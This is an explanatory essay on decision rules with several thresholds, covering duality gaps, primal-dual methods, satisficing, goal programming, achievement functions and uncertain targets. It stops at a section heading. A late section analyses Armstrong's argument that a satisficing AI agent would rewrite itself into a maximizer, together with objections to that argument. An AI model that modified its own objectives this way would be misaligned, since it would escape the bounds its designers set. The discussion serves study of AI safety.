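The maximum of the three values is smallest at λ = 1, where 10 − 4λ = 6λ and both extreme options reach 6. The dual value is therefore 6, while the best acceptable score is 4, so the duality gap is 2. At every multiplier, at least one extreme option beats (4, 4).

A lottery explains the figure of 6. If the agent could choose (10, 0) with a probability of 60% and (0, 10) with a probability of 40%, its average payoff would be (6, 4), which meets the threshold on average and gives 6 of the first desire. On a graph, (6, 4) lies on the straight line between the two extreme options, and (4, 4) lies below it. The Lagrangian gives an option on that line the same score as a mixture of its ends, so its ceiling is the best that randomizing could achieve. An agent that may not randomize can't reach that ceiling. The lottery also doesn't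 help an agent that needs 4 of the second desire in the actual outcome, because 60% of the time it gives none.

This is why Szepesvári's example has ties but no gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that constrained decision processes have no gap if the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every threshold. The proof counts how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, discounting later visits. For any two policies and any mixture of their counts, some policy has exactly those mixed counts. Expected rewards depend only on the counts, so every mixture of achievable payoff vectors is also achievable. Any option below the line between two others is therefore worse than some mixture of them.

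Randomizing may not be acceptable, however. Szepesvári points out that a company would struggle to explain why chance decided what a customer saw on its website. The gap can also return if the agent doesn't know how its environment works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the duality gap is positive unless the ends of the range coincide.

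A gap can also occur when the options vary smoothly. Ramirez and colleagues use an example with two costs, cos x and sin x, where x lies between 0 and π/2. The aim is to minimize the first while keeping the second below a limit. With a limit of 0.6, the best choice has costs of 0.8 and 0.6, and the multiplier is 0.75. No fixed weight on the second cost selects this choice. Any weight below 1 leads to costs of 0 and 1, which break the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to costs of 1 and 0, which is stricter than necessary.

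Using the multiplier itself as the weight doesn't help. The weighted total, which is meant to be minimized, is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25 at the best choice, compared with 0.75 and 1 at the two ends. The slope at the best choice is zero, as stationarity requires, but the total is at its highest there. Outside convex problems, a zero slope may occur at the worst option as well as the best.

Ramirez and colleagues note that optimizing one objective while setting thresholds for the others can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, including those that weighted sums miss.

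### Adjusting the multipliers round by round

An agent that doesn't know the multipliers can look for them as it goes. Primal-dual methods do this by alternating between the choice, which mathematicians call the primal variable, and the multipliers, the dual variables. A simple version works as follows:

1. Start with every multiplier at 0.
2. Choose the option that maximizes the score with the current multipliers, or move a small step toward it.
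3. Compare each desire's level with its threshold.
4. If the level falls short, raise the multiplier in proportion to the shortfall. If the level exceeds the threshold, lower the multiplier in the same proportion, but never below 0.
5. Repeat from the second step.

We can try this with the square-root agent and its threshold of 6, measuring friendship as √friendship and changing the multiplier by half the shortfall each round. The hours with friends rise from 4.76 to 5.39, then 5.66, then 5.80, and they approach 6 as friendship's total weight approaches 1.28.

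The linear agent never settles. Suppose its threshold is 4 units of friendship, an hour with friends produces 1 unit, and the multiplier changes by 0.02 for each unit of shortfall or surplus.

| Round | Multiplier | Friendship's total weight | Hours with friends | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 10 | −0.12 |
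| 4 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 10 | −0.12 |

After the fifth round, the multiplier is back at 0 and the cycle starts again. Over the five rounds, the agent averages four hours with friends and 6.6 units of income, which is exactly the constrained maximizer's choice. But it doesn't choose anything like that combination in any single round, because it spends no time with friends in three rounds and earns no income in the other two.

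Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of past shortfalls. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. If both multipliers are 1, every policy scores the same, and at any other values the best policy neglects at least one region. The researchers therefore keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts, so it switches regions whenever one has fallen too far behind. They prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run averages meet every threshold with probability one. The average of the maximized reward comes within a margin of the optimum, and smaller updates make that margin smaller.

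The same four researchers wrote in the 2019 paper on duality gaps that primal-dual methods converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. But their later paper shows that these methods don't in general converge to an optimal policy, so one can't stop at an arbitrary round and keep the agent's current policy.

Szepesvári suggests a different remedy: changing the policy slowly and the multipliers quickly. In a small simulation, this brought the choice to its optimum, though it oscillated and converged slowly. He had not seen a complete analysis of this method. When he reversed the speeds, as he says most papers on the subject do, the choice kept swinging between its extremes. The linear agent above swings for the same reason, since it reorganizes its whole day every time the multiplier changes slightly.

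Changing multipliers can also reach options that no fixed weight selects. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct answer to the cos x and sin x problem at every limit they tested, but they had to use an update that responds strongly to the current violation as well as to the accumulated one.

### What a single reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. If so, a designer could in principle replace any set of thresholds with one well-chosen reward. Skalse and Abate examine when this is possible for rewards that depend only on the current state and action in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023).

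The paper treats a task as a ranking of all policies and proves that if a single reward reproduces a ranking built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. So if no weighted sum can reproduce such a ranking, no single reward of this kind can either.

Two of the rankings they consider use thresholds. One counts how many thresholds a policy meets, and no single reward can express it if some policies meet a threshold that others miss. The other ranks policies that meet a threshold on one reward by how much of a second reward they earn, and policies that miss it by how close they come. A single reward can express this second ranking only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

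Suppose the 10-hour agent requires 4 units of friendship and otherwise wants income. Moving from no hours with friends to two is an improvement because the agent gets closer to its threshold. Moving from four hours to six makes things worse because the agent loses income it could have kept. A weighted sum of friendship and income can't rise until four hours and then fall, because it can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat along the line of possible splits.

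The theorem is about rankings, as Skalse and Abate say. If the task is only to get the agent to follow one particular policy, a suitable reward always exists, provided that the policy doesn't randomize and depends only on the current state. They defend the stricter definition on the grounds that learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect policies correctly. That is a good reason to care about rankings, but the title of a 2022 paper with the same argument, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, suggests a broader result. A designer who already knew that the solution to the constrained problem was four hours with friends could reward that choice directly, but the reward wouldn't have helped to find the solution.

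The theorem separates linear scoring from everything else, so it doesn't favor thresholds over sums in general. For example, adding the square roots of two expected totals produces a ranking that no weighted sum of the totals can match, so a single reward can't express that ranking either. The theorem also assumes the agent's states stay the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues get around this by making the current multipliers part of the state, so the reward for an action can depend on how far each desire has fallen behind.

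## What does the agent do when no option passes, or when several do?

A threshold agent sorts its options into those that pass and those that fail, which settles the choice only if exactly one passes. In the 10-hour example with thresholds of 4, every split that gives friends between 4 and 6.36 hours passes. If friendship took longer to produce, there might be no split that passes. Simon's Rule E covers neither case, and every proposal for handling them adds information that the thresholds don't contain. Simon's argument holds only if that information amounts to less than the weights his chooser lacks.

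### Choosing among options that pass

Under Simon's simplest rule, the agent takes the first satisfactory option it finds. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate.

When several options pass, the agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches. If the 10-hour agent starts from a day of pure work and considers moving time to friends one half-hour at a time, it stops at (4, 6.6). If it starts from a day spent entirely with friends and moves half-hours to work, it stops at (6, 4.4). Neither stopping point reflects a preference. Simon conceded that he had no theory of the order in which people examine alternatives, so he could not predict which checkmate the chess player would choose. Selling a house is easier to analyze because the buyers determine the order of the offers.

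The agent could instead maximize another desire, such as sleeping late. Meeting both thresholds takes 4 + 3.64 = 7.64 hours, which leaves 2.36 for sleep. This picks out a single option without any weights, but it keeps friendship and income at their minimums, because any hour above a minimum could go to sleep. That is fine if four hours with friends really is enough, but it gives the wrong result for an agent that would rather have a fifth hour with friends than a second hour of sleep.

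The last possibility is to raise the thresholds until few options pass. Under Simon's principle, levels rise as long as good options are easy to find, and he expected this to leave a nearly unique solution. With two levels, though, the solution depends on how they rise:

- If both rise at the same rate, the last split to pass is (5.24, 5.24).
- If only the income level rises, it is (4, 6.6).
- If only the friendship level rises, it is (6.36, 4).

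Other schedules lead to the splits in between. Simon's principle doesn't specify a schedule, so it leaves open the choice that weights would have determined.

### Lowering the levels or finding new options

If an hour with friends produces only 0.5 units of friendship, reaching 4 takes eight hours. Reaching 4 in income still takes 3.64, so the agent would need 11.6 hours but has only 10.

Simon said the agent can either lower its aspiration level or look for options it hadn't considered. If it found an activity with friends that produced at least 0.63 units an hour, it could keep both thresholds. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on search rather than on lowering its level. He added that an agent could work out how persistent to be if it could measure payoffs and search costs in money, but that the agent he described generally doesn't know these costs.

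He had some informal evidence that people search for new options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the listed options and tried to invent safer ones.

Searching for more options is the better response when it works, because the agent doesn't have to lower any aspiration level. When it fails, the agent has to lower at least one, and Simon didn't explain which.

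### Selten's order of urgency

The economist Reinhard Selten gave an answer in aspiration adaptation theory, which he and Heinz Sauermann first published in 1962. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, describes an agent with several goals that it can't trade off against one another. Each goal has a scale of separate levels, and the agent's aspirations are one level from each scale. The agent doesn't know in advance which combinations are feasible, but it can find out about any one of them. It then proceeds as follows:

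1. If the current combination is feasible, try raising the most urgent goal by one step.
2. If that isn't feasible, try the next most urgent goal, and so on.
3. When no goal can go up, stop and carry out the plan.
4. If the starting combination isn't feasible, lower one particular goal, the "retreat variable", until the combination becomes feasible. Then start again from the first step.

The most urgent goal can change along the way. In the case where an hour with friends produces one unit of friendship, suppose the agent moves in whole units from (4, 4). If friendship is more urgent at first, the agent tries (5, 4), which is feasible. If income is then more urgent, it moves to (5, 5), which takes 9.55 hours. Both (6, 5) and (5, 6) would take more than 10 hours, so it stops. An agent that always found income more urgent would have stopped at (4, 6). Selten's agent doesn't compare these two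 results to see which is better.

When friendship takes twice as long, (4, 4) is infeasible and the outcome depends on the retreat variable. An agent that retreats from friendship drops to (3, 4), which takes 9.64 hours, and can't then raise either level. An agent that retreats from income has to drop it two steps, to (4, 2).

Selten pictures a firm whose top managers set levels for profit or sales and ask their departments whether they can achieve them. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, stress that Selten's theory has no substitution rate between goals. They also quote his modest 1998 description of it as "a useful point of departure". He reports that participants in two experiments largely followed its rules for changing levels.

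This method stays closest to Simon's chooser of all those discussed here. It needs an order of urgency and a step size for each goal, but no weights or combined score, so the agent can't tell when it is making a bad trade. The agent that retreats from income gives up two units of income to protect one unit of friendship, and it would do the same if it had to give up 20.

### Adding up the shortfalls

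When no option passes, operations researchers usually choose the one that falls short by the least. The best-known method for this is goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed in the 1950s. It was first used in 1955, for an executive pay formula at General Electric. In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations (Part I)* (1975), Charnes and Cooper describe its goals as conditions to meet "as closely as possible".

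For each desire, the method splits the difference between the level vᵢ and the threshold kᵢ into two parts:

vᵢ + nᵢ − pᵢ = kᵢ

Here nᵢ is the shortfall, pᵢ is the excess, and at least one of them is zero. The agent then minimizes a weighted total of whichever parts it doesn't want. If only shortfalls are unwanted, it minimizes

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₙnₙ.

González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, reproduce an example from the 1961 book in which Charnes and Cooper named the method. Two quantities must satisfy 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 and 5x₁ ≤ 10. The planner also wants x₁ + x₂ to reach 8 and x₂ − x₁ to reach 4, but x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 6. If only shortfalls count, the best plan is (0, 6), which misses the first goal by 2 and exceeds the second by 2. If excesses count equally, the best plan is (0.8, 4.8), which misses the first goal by 2.4 and meets the second exactly. So the planner has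 to decide whether each goal is a minimum or an exact target.

In the 10-hour example, the thresholds are minimums and no option meets both. With equal weights, the smallest total shortfall is 0.82, at (3.18, 4). The agent works just long enough to earn 4 and spends the remaining 6.36 hours with friends. Moving an hour from work to friends would reduce the friendship shortfall by 0.5 but create an income shortfall of 1.1.

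This method brings back both the weights and the combined score. Minimizing the weighted shortfalls is the same as maximizing

w₁ min(v₁, k₁) + … + wₙ min(vₙ, kₙ),

in which each desire counts at a fixed rate up to its threshold and then stops counting. González-Pachón and Romero likewise note that weighted goal programming maximizes an additive utility function.

The sudden switches of the linear sum also return in a milder form. If friendship's weight rises past 2.2, the choice jumps from (3.18, 4) to (4, 2.2). It doesn't jump to a corner, because neither desire counts beyond 4. But this depends on the thresholds being modest. If both thresholds were 11, no split would exceed either one, so the caps would never apply. The agent would be maximizing an ordinary sum, and with equal weights it would choose (0, 11).

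Even the effect of equal weights depends on the units. If the agent recorded income in units four times as large, its income threshold would be 1 instead of 4, and an hour of work would earn 0.275 instead of 1.1. That is less than the 0.5 units of friendship an hour produces, so the agent would choose (4, 2.2) in the old units. González-Pachón and Romero recommend dividing each shortfall by its threshold, which puts every goal on a percentage scale. This removes the dependence on units, but it also fixes an exchange rate between goals, since missing any threshold by 10% now counts the same.

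Goal programming can also miss an option that is better on one goal and no worse on the others. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992) give an example in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* with two quantities to minimize and targets of 0 and 3. The first quantity can't go below 1. The method accepts 1 and 3, although 1 and 2 are available, because beating a target counts no more than meeting it. González-Pachón and Romero think critics have exaggerated this problem, since a second round of optimization that rewards beating the targets can fix it. But an agent that adds this round no longer treats meeting the thresholds as enough.

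### Minimizing the largest shortfall

The agent can instead look only at the desire that falls furthest short. It chooses the option with the smallest D such that

wᵢnᵢ ≤ D for every desire i.

With equal weights, the agent spends 6.875 hours with friends and gets (3.44, 3.44), which is 0.56 below the threshold for each desire. Lowering both thresholds together until some option passes gives the same split, so this is one way to make Simon's advice precise.

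Minimizing the largest shortfall doesn't let a gain in one desire make up for a larger shortfall in another, but it still requires a common scale to tell which shortfall is larger. It can also lead to the kind of extreme trade-off it is meant to avoid. Suppose an hour with friends produced only 0.05 units of friendship. The smallest total shortfall would come from (0.32, 4), but an agent minimizing the largest shortfall would choose (0.48, 0.48), giving up 88% of its income to gain 0.16 units of friendship.

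González-Pachón and Romero describe a compromise that minimizes (1 − λ)D plus λ times the total shortfall, where λ lies between 0 and 1. They say it can find intermediate solutions "if they exist", but the example with 0.5 units an hour has none. The agent chooses (3.44, 3.44) when λ is below about 0.45 and (3.18, 4) when it is above.

### Wierzbicki's achievement function

Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, wanted one formula for both feasible and infeasible thresholds. He imagined a boss who sets aspiration levels and a staff that proposes plans. If the levels are out of reach, the staff comes as close as it can. If the levels can be exceeded, it allocates the surplus by its own judgment. If they are just attainable, it must deliver exactly what the boss asked for.

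Let a desire's surplus be vᵢ − kᵢ, which is negative if the desire falls short. One of Wierzbicki's achievement functions is

s = min(ρ × the smallest surplus, the sum of all surpluses),

where ρ is a fixed number, here 3. The staff picks the option with the highest s.

In the infeasible example, some desire always has a negative surplus. This makes three times the smallest surplus lower than the sum of the surpluses, so the staff minimizes the largest shortfall and proposes (3.44, 3.44). If an hour with friends again produces one unit, the staff proposes (4.84, 5.68). Work adds more to the sum, so the staff shifts time toward it until friendship's surplus of 0.84 is one third of the total, 2.52. The boss can also tell from the sign of the highest s whether the levels are unattainable (negative), just attainable (zero) or leave room to improve every desire (positive).

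The boss can get the agent to choose any Pareto-optimal option by setting the levels equal to that option's payoffs. The option then has zero surplus on every desire, so it scores 0. Another option could score 0 or more only by doing at least as well on every desire, and no option with different payoffs does, because the first is Pareto-optimal. This works even if the Pareto front isn't convex. If the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), for example, no weights select (4, 4). Setting both levels to 4 selects it, because it then scores 0 and the other two score −12.

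Ogryczak and Lahoda attribute the difference between goal programming and achievement functions to a single sign. Goal programming ignores or penalizes results beyond the aspiration level, while an achievement function rewards them. Their version multiplies each surplus by a scaling factor. To break ties, it adds a small multiple of the sum, which guarantees a Pareto-optimal choice.

The scaling factors and ρ act as weights, and s is a combined score. Wierzbicki argues that these numbers matter much less than weights in a sum, because the boss can get any Pareto-optimal option by moving the levels, whatever the staff's numbers are. The boss doesn't have to state any weights, and the staff can later calculate the weights that match its proposal. At (3.44, 3.44), a unit of friendship is worth 2.2 units of income.

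The staff still has to optimize. Wierzbicki acknowledged the objection that people settle for satisfactory decisions because they have no time to optimize, but replied that the model can allow for the staff's limited time. This reply suits an organization or a person with a computer better than Simon's lone job-seeker.

### Meeting the thresholds in order of priority

An agent that can't compare shortfalls may still be able to rank its desires by importance. In lexicographic goal programming, it minimizes the shortfall on the most important desire, then uses the next desire only to choose among the options that tie, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

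If friendship comes first, the agent considers only splits with at least eight hours for friends, since these have no friendship shortfall. Among them, the income shortfall is smallest at exactly eight hours, so the agent chooses (4, 2.2). If income comes first, the agent chooses (3.18, 4).

| Rule | What it needs besides thresholds | Choice | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selten's theory, retreating from friendship | Order of urgency, step sizes | (3, 4) | 1 |
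| Selten's theory, retreating from income | Order of urgency, step sizes | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Smallest total shortfall | Weights | (3.18, 4) | 0.82 |
| Smallest largest shortfall | A common scale | (3.44, 3.44) | 1.13 |
| Wierzbicki's function | A common scale and ρ | (3.44, 3.44) | 1.13 |
| Friendship first | Order of priority | (4, 2.2) | 1.8 |

Charnes and Cooper write such priorities as "preemptive" weights, meaning that no real number times the second weight can equal the first. In this example, an ordinary weight above 2.2 on friendship's shortfall would lead to the same choice. That figure would rise if friendship became harder to produce, but the priority wouldn't change. González-Pachón and Romero argue that lexicographic orders are incompatible with utility functions because the preferences behind such orders aren't continuous. An agent with a lexicographic order would accept any income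 shortfall to remove the slightest friendship shortfall.

Thresholds make these orders much less severe. If the agent wanted as much friendship as possible before considering income, it would spend all 10 hours with friends and get (5, 0). With a friendship threshold of 4, it can spend the last two hours working. But a friendship threshold of 5 would again take all 10 hours, and the income threshold would have no effect.

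In practice, some priorities often cannot affect the result. González-Pachón and Romero cite a study by Amador and Romero, who checked more than 20 published applications for such priorities. All but one application had at least one such priority level, about half had two or more, and over a quarter of all the goals were redundant. This is more likely when the list of priorities is long or the thresholds are close to the best achievable level. An agent can therefore have income as a goal without income affecting its choice.

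### Are the levels arbitrary?

Critics can object that all these methods start from numbers somebody made up. Why should friendship need 4 and not 3 or 5?

Simon's example of a house seller shows that a threshold can be justified. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must accept the last. Waiting for the last offer brings $15,000 on average, so the seller should refuse anything lower on the second day. Following this rule brings $16,250 on average from the second day on, so that is the right threshold for the first day. Simon's general formula works backward in the same way.

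That reasoning is hard to apply to several desires. If the seller also cared about who moved in, waiting would bring an expected price and an expected quality of neighbor. To decide whether an offer beat that combination, the seller would need to know how much money a better neighbor was worth.

The starting point also matters when the agent adjusts its levels with experience. Suppose an hour with friends gives Selten's agent one unit, and the lower of its two levels is always the more urgent. From (4, 4), the agent raises its levels to (5, 5). From (1, 7), it raises them to (3, 7) and stops. Both starting points are feasible, so the agent never has to lower a level, and in the second case it keeps its high initial demand for income.

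Some aspiration levels come from outside the agent. Wierzbicki mentions environmental and safety standards a manufacturer must meet, and the level of consumption a person needs to subsist. These thresholds are no more arbitrary than the law or need behind them, though few people could point to a similar law or need that sets a threshold for friendship.

The same objection applies to weights, and in the linear example an arbitrary weight does more damage. If an agent that maximizes the equal-weight sum sets its friendship threshold at 4 when 3.9 would have been right, it spends six extra minutes with friends. If it uses weights alone, an even smaller error in a weight near the switching point of 1.1 moves all 10 hours. A plain threshold agent is more fragile than this constrained maximizer, because it has only a narrow range of acceptable splits when both thresholds are 5.2 and none when they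 are 5.3.

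## What happens to thresholds when outcomes are uncertain and choices come in sequence?

In the 10-hour example, the agent knows what each split of its day will bring. Suppose it can also flip a coin that gives (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. The average payoff is (5, 5). If both thresholds are 4, the flip gives enough friendship and enough income on average, but it never gives enough of both at once.

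Whether a threshold agent should accept the flip depends on whether the level must reach the threshold in every possible outcome, with some stated probability, or on average.

### Every outcome, most outcomes or the average

Under Simon's Rule E, an option passes only if all its possible outcomes do. An outcome threshold can also allow some chance of failure, for example by requiring both desires to reach 4 with a probability of at least 90%. An expectation threshold, the kind that constrained decision processes use, applies only to the average across outcomes.

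| Option | Average payoff | Chance that both reach 4 | Passes in every outcome | Passes with 90% probability | Passes on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | (4, 4) | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 95% (5, 5), 5% (5, 0) | (5, 4.75) | 95% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50% (10, 0), 50% (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 0% | No | No | Yes |
| 50% (10, 10), 50% (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| 95% (4, 4), 5% (0, 0) | (3.8, 3.8) | 95% | No | Yes | No |

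The last row shows that the average isn't always the easiest test to pass. That option almost always meets both thresholds but never exceeds them, so the small chance of (0, 0) pulls both averages below the thresholds.

The two coin flips have the same averages and give each desire a 50% chance of reaching 4, but one flip satisfies both desires together half the time and the other never does. So anyone who states a probability also has to say whether it applies to each desire separately or to all of them together. For example, if each of ten desires has a 90% chance of reaching its threshold and no two ever fall short together, exactly one falls short every time.

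Simon thought an option's possible outcomes posed the same problem as a person's several desires, since both give the chooser a list of payoffs to combine. The usual method for outcomes is to weight each payoff by its probability and add, while Simon's rule instead requires every outcome to meet a minimum payoff. Expectation thresholds set a separate minimum for each desire but average across outcomes. More income therefore can't make up for lost friendship, but more friendship in one outcome can make up for less in another. For example, a 4% chance of 100 units of friendship averages 4 units and meets a threshold of 4, even though the agent has a 96% chance of getting none.

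Relying on the average can be reasonable if the outcomes accumulate. An agent that flips the first coin on each of 100 days has about a 96% chance of ending up with at least 400 units of each desire, an average of 4 a day. But if there is only one flip, the average is an outcome that can't happen. Rule E has the opposite problem. Almost any plan has some remote outcome in which a desire falls short, so an agent that counted all such outcomes would reject almost every plan.

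### Scoring success as 1 and failure as 0

Suppose the agent gives an outcome a score of 1 if every desire reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise, then picks the option with the highest average score. If an option meets all the thresholds with probability p, its average score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

So the agent maximizes its chance of meeting the thresholds. It is also an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, meaning it assigns a number to each outcome and maximizes the average of that number. Of the options in the table, it would choose the guaranteed (4, 4), while an agent that adds friendship and income with equal weights would prefer either coin flip.

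An agent like this never wants more than enough friendship, but it always wants more certainty. The split (4, 6.6) fails if the agent's friends leave ten minutes early, so the agent would choose a split nearer the middle of the acceptable range. If at least one option is sure to pass, it accepts exactly the options that Rule E accepts. If no option is sure to pass, it takes the one with the best odds, even if they are only 2%. Simon's chooser would instead look for new options or lower its levels. An agent that accepts any option with at least a 90% chance of success is different because it also sets a threshold for certainty.

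Expectation thresholds don't fit this scheme. With thresholds of 4, the agent accepts the flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) but rejects either outcome when it is certain. If the agent judged options by an average score, the flip's score would lie halfway between the other two, so the flip could reach a required score only if at least one of them did.

### Thresholds the agent is unsure of

A score that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold is crude, since few people think 3.9 units of friendship are worthless and 4 are perfect. But a smooth score can also describe a threshold if the agent doesn't know exactly where it lies.

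*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that, for lotteries over money, maximizing an average score can be equivalent to maximizing the chance of reaching an uncertain threshold. Suppose one house seller's score rises evenly from 0 at $10,000 to 1 at $20,000, so $15,000 scores 0.5. Another seller needs a particular amount but knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, so $15,000 has a 50% chance of being enough. Each price's score for the first seller equals its chance of being enough for the second, so the two rank all uncertain prices the same way. The same holds for any bounded score that never falls as the outcome improves, because it can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and treated as the probability that an outcome reaches an uncertain threshold.

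*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) starts from Simon's satisficer and reaches the same equivalence under Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility. If someone obeys those axioms, you can't tell from their choices whether they are maximizing a utility or their chance of reaching an uncertain target. Diminishing returns then mean that the target is more likely to be low than high, so the first units add the most to the chance of reaching it.

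This equivalence is mathematical and doesn't show that anyone has such a threshold in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offered three interpretations of the uncertain benchmark and admitted that none seemed completely convincing. The equivalence also requires the threshold to be independent of the option. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor choosing between stock portfolios. The investor needs a higher return when inflation is high, and inflation may also affect the portfolios, so a utility that depends only on the rate of return no longer works. Expected utility is therefore a special case of ranking options by their chance of beating a benchmark (Castagnoli and LiCalzi 2006, *Benchmarking real-valued acts*).

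An agent with several desires also has to decide how many thresholds matter. Suppose that, for both friendship and income, a level v has a probability of v/(1 + v) of being enough, and that the two thresholds are independent.

| Payoff | Chance that friendship is enough | Chance that income is enough | Expected number of thresholds met | Chance that both are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6.6) | 80% | 87% | 1.67 | 69% |
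| (0, 21) | 0% | 95% | 0.95 | 0% |

Adding the two chances gives the score of the earlier agent that added v/(1 + v) for each desire, so we can describe that agent as maximizing the expected number of thresholds it meets. An agent that needs to meet both thresholds multiplies the chances instead, as Bordley and LiCalzi do. They also allow more complicated requirements. For example, a house might be worth buying if it has a reasonable price, or both a good location and adequate facilities.

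*Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares such requirements to the ways a machine can fail. A machine whose parts work in series fails if any part does, like an agent that needs every desire satisfied. A machine whose parts work in parallel fails only if all of them do. The flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) always meets exactly one threshold, so it never satisfies an agent that needs both but always satisfies one that needs either. Castagnoli and Li Calzi similarly rank payoffs with several components in two ways, by the chance of reaching the benchmark on all of them or by the chance of reaching it on at least one. The two rankings are the same when there is only one component.

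The equivalence between utilities and thresholds no longer holds here. An agent that is content if either desire reaches 4 gives (10, 0) and (0, 10) a score of 1 and (0, 0) a score of 0. No pair of uncertain thresholds that must both be met could produce these scores. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) always met both thresholds, neither threshold could ever be above 0, so (0, 0) would always meet both as well. Requiring only one threshold to be met fixes this case, but Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, show that some utility functions for several attributes cannot be described with targets at all. They recommend caution in using targets for several attributes.

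In *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* (2007), Tsetlin and Winkler also establish when it helps and when it hurts for levels or thresholds to move together more closely. The thresholds themselves may be uncertain, as when a company developing a product aims to match its best competitors on cost, quality and features without knowing what those competitors will achieve. The two coin flips illustrate both effects. An agent that needs both desires met prefers the flip in which they rise and fall together, one that needs only one met prefers the flip in which they move in opposite directions, and one that adds them with equal weights has no preference.

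### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer

In a short post from 2011, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong considered an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a certain level. If the score is the number of paperclips it makes and the level is 9, the agent can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. This looks safer than an agent that always wants more paperclips. But suppose the agent can rewrite its own program. Armstrong argued as follows:

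1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. The expected score is therefore at least as high if a maximizer makes the later decisions, unless others punish the agent for being one.
3. So if some strategy would bring the satisficer to its level, turning into a maximizer and letting that maximizer carry on would do so too.
4. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier way to succeed.

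He concluded that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless something very well designed prevents this move.

The argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, which is a weaker claim than the one in the post's title. Several readers objected that a satisficer already expecting to reach its level would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that the agent might fall below its level if it stayed as it was, while becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement.

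In one reader's example, Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she first turned herself into a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Only becoming a maximizer meets her threshold, so she makes the change before the toss.

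However, Sally only needs to refuse one offer, not become a maximizer in general. Armstrong's readers pointed out that an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance and stuck to it would plan to turn down the 9. Her difficulty comes from using the same level before and after the toss. Winning has to make up for the chance of losing, so after a win 9 is no longer enough. It also matters that 9 is the highest average anyone could get from this game, since a satisficer that demands the maximum has to act like a maximizer, whether or not it rewrites itself.

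### Folding several thresholds into one

Sally has one desire. Another reader objected that the argument fails for an agent with several, because maximizing one of them could ruin its chance of getting enough of another. Armstrong thought that this case reduces to the first. If the agent wants the expected value of U1 to exceed N1 and the expected value of U2 to exceed N2, he suggested, it can define

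U3 = min(U1 − N1, U2 − N2)

and require the expected value of U3 to exceed 0.

The coin flip shows that the two goals differ. With both thresholds at 4, heads gives min(10 − 4, 0 − 4) = −4, and tails gives min(0 − 4, 10 − 4) = −4. So the expected value of U3 is −4, even though both averages are 5 and exceed their thresholds by 1.

The expected value of U3 cannot exceed the smaller of the two average surpluses, because U3 takes the worse surplus separately in every outcome. An option that passes the combined test therefore passes both original tests, but an option can pass both original tests and fail the combined one. The combined test also doesn't guarantee that both desires get enough in any particular outcome. An even chance of (20, 20) and (0, 0) gives U3 an expected value of (16 − 4)/2 = 6, so it passes, although both desires get nothing half the time.

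To keep the original goal, the agent has to average first and then take the minimum:

min(E[U1] − N1, E[U2] − N2),

where E stands for the expected value. For the coin flip this is 1. An agent could turn itself into a maximizer of this quantity, so Armstrong's argument survives in a modified form. But this maximizer isn't the one that most people fear. It gains nothing by raising one desire at the expense of another that is already closer to its threshold. The reader who raised the objection added that the more desires such an agent counted, the harder it would be to neglect the ones left out, since they would probably depend on some that were included. Armstrong answered only that several thresholds are equivalent to one, which the coin flip contradicts.

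### Caps and upper limits

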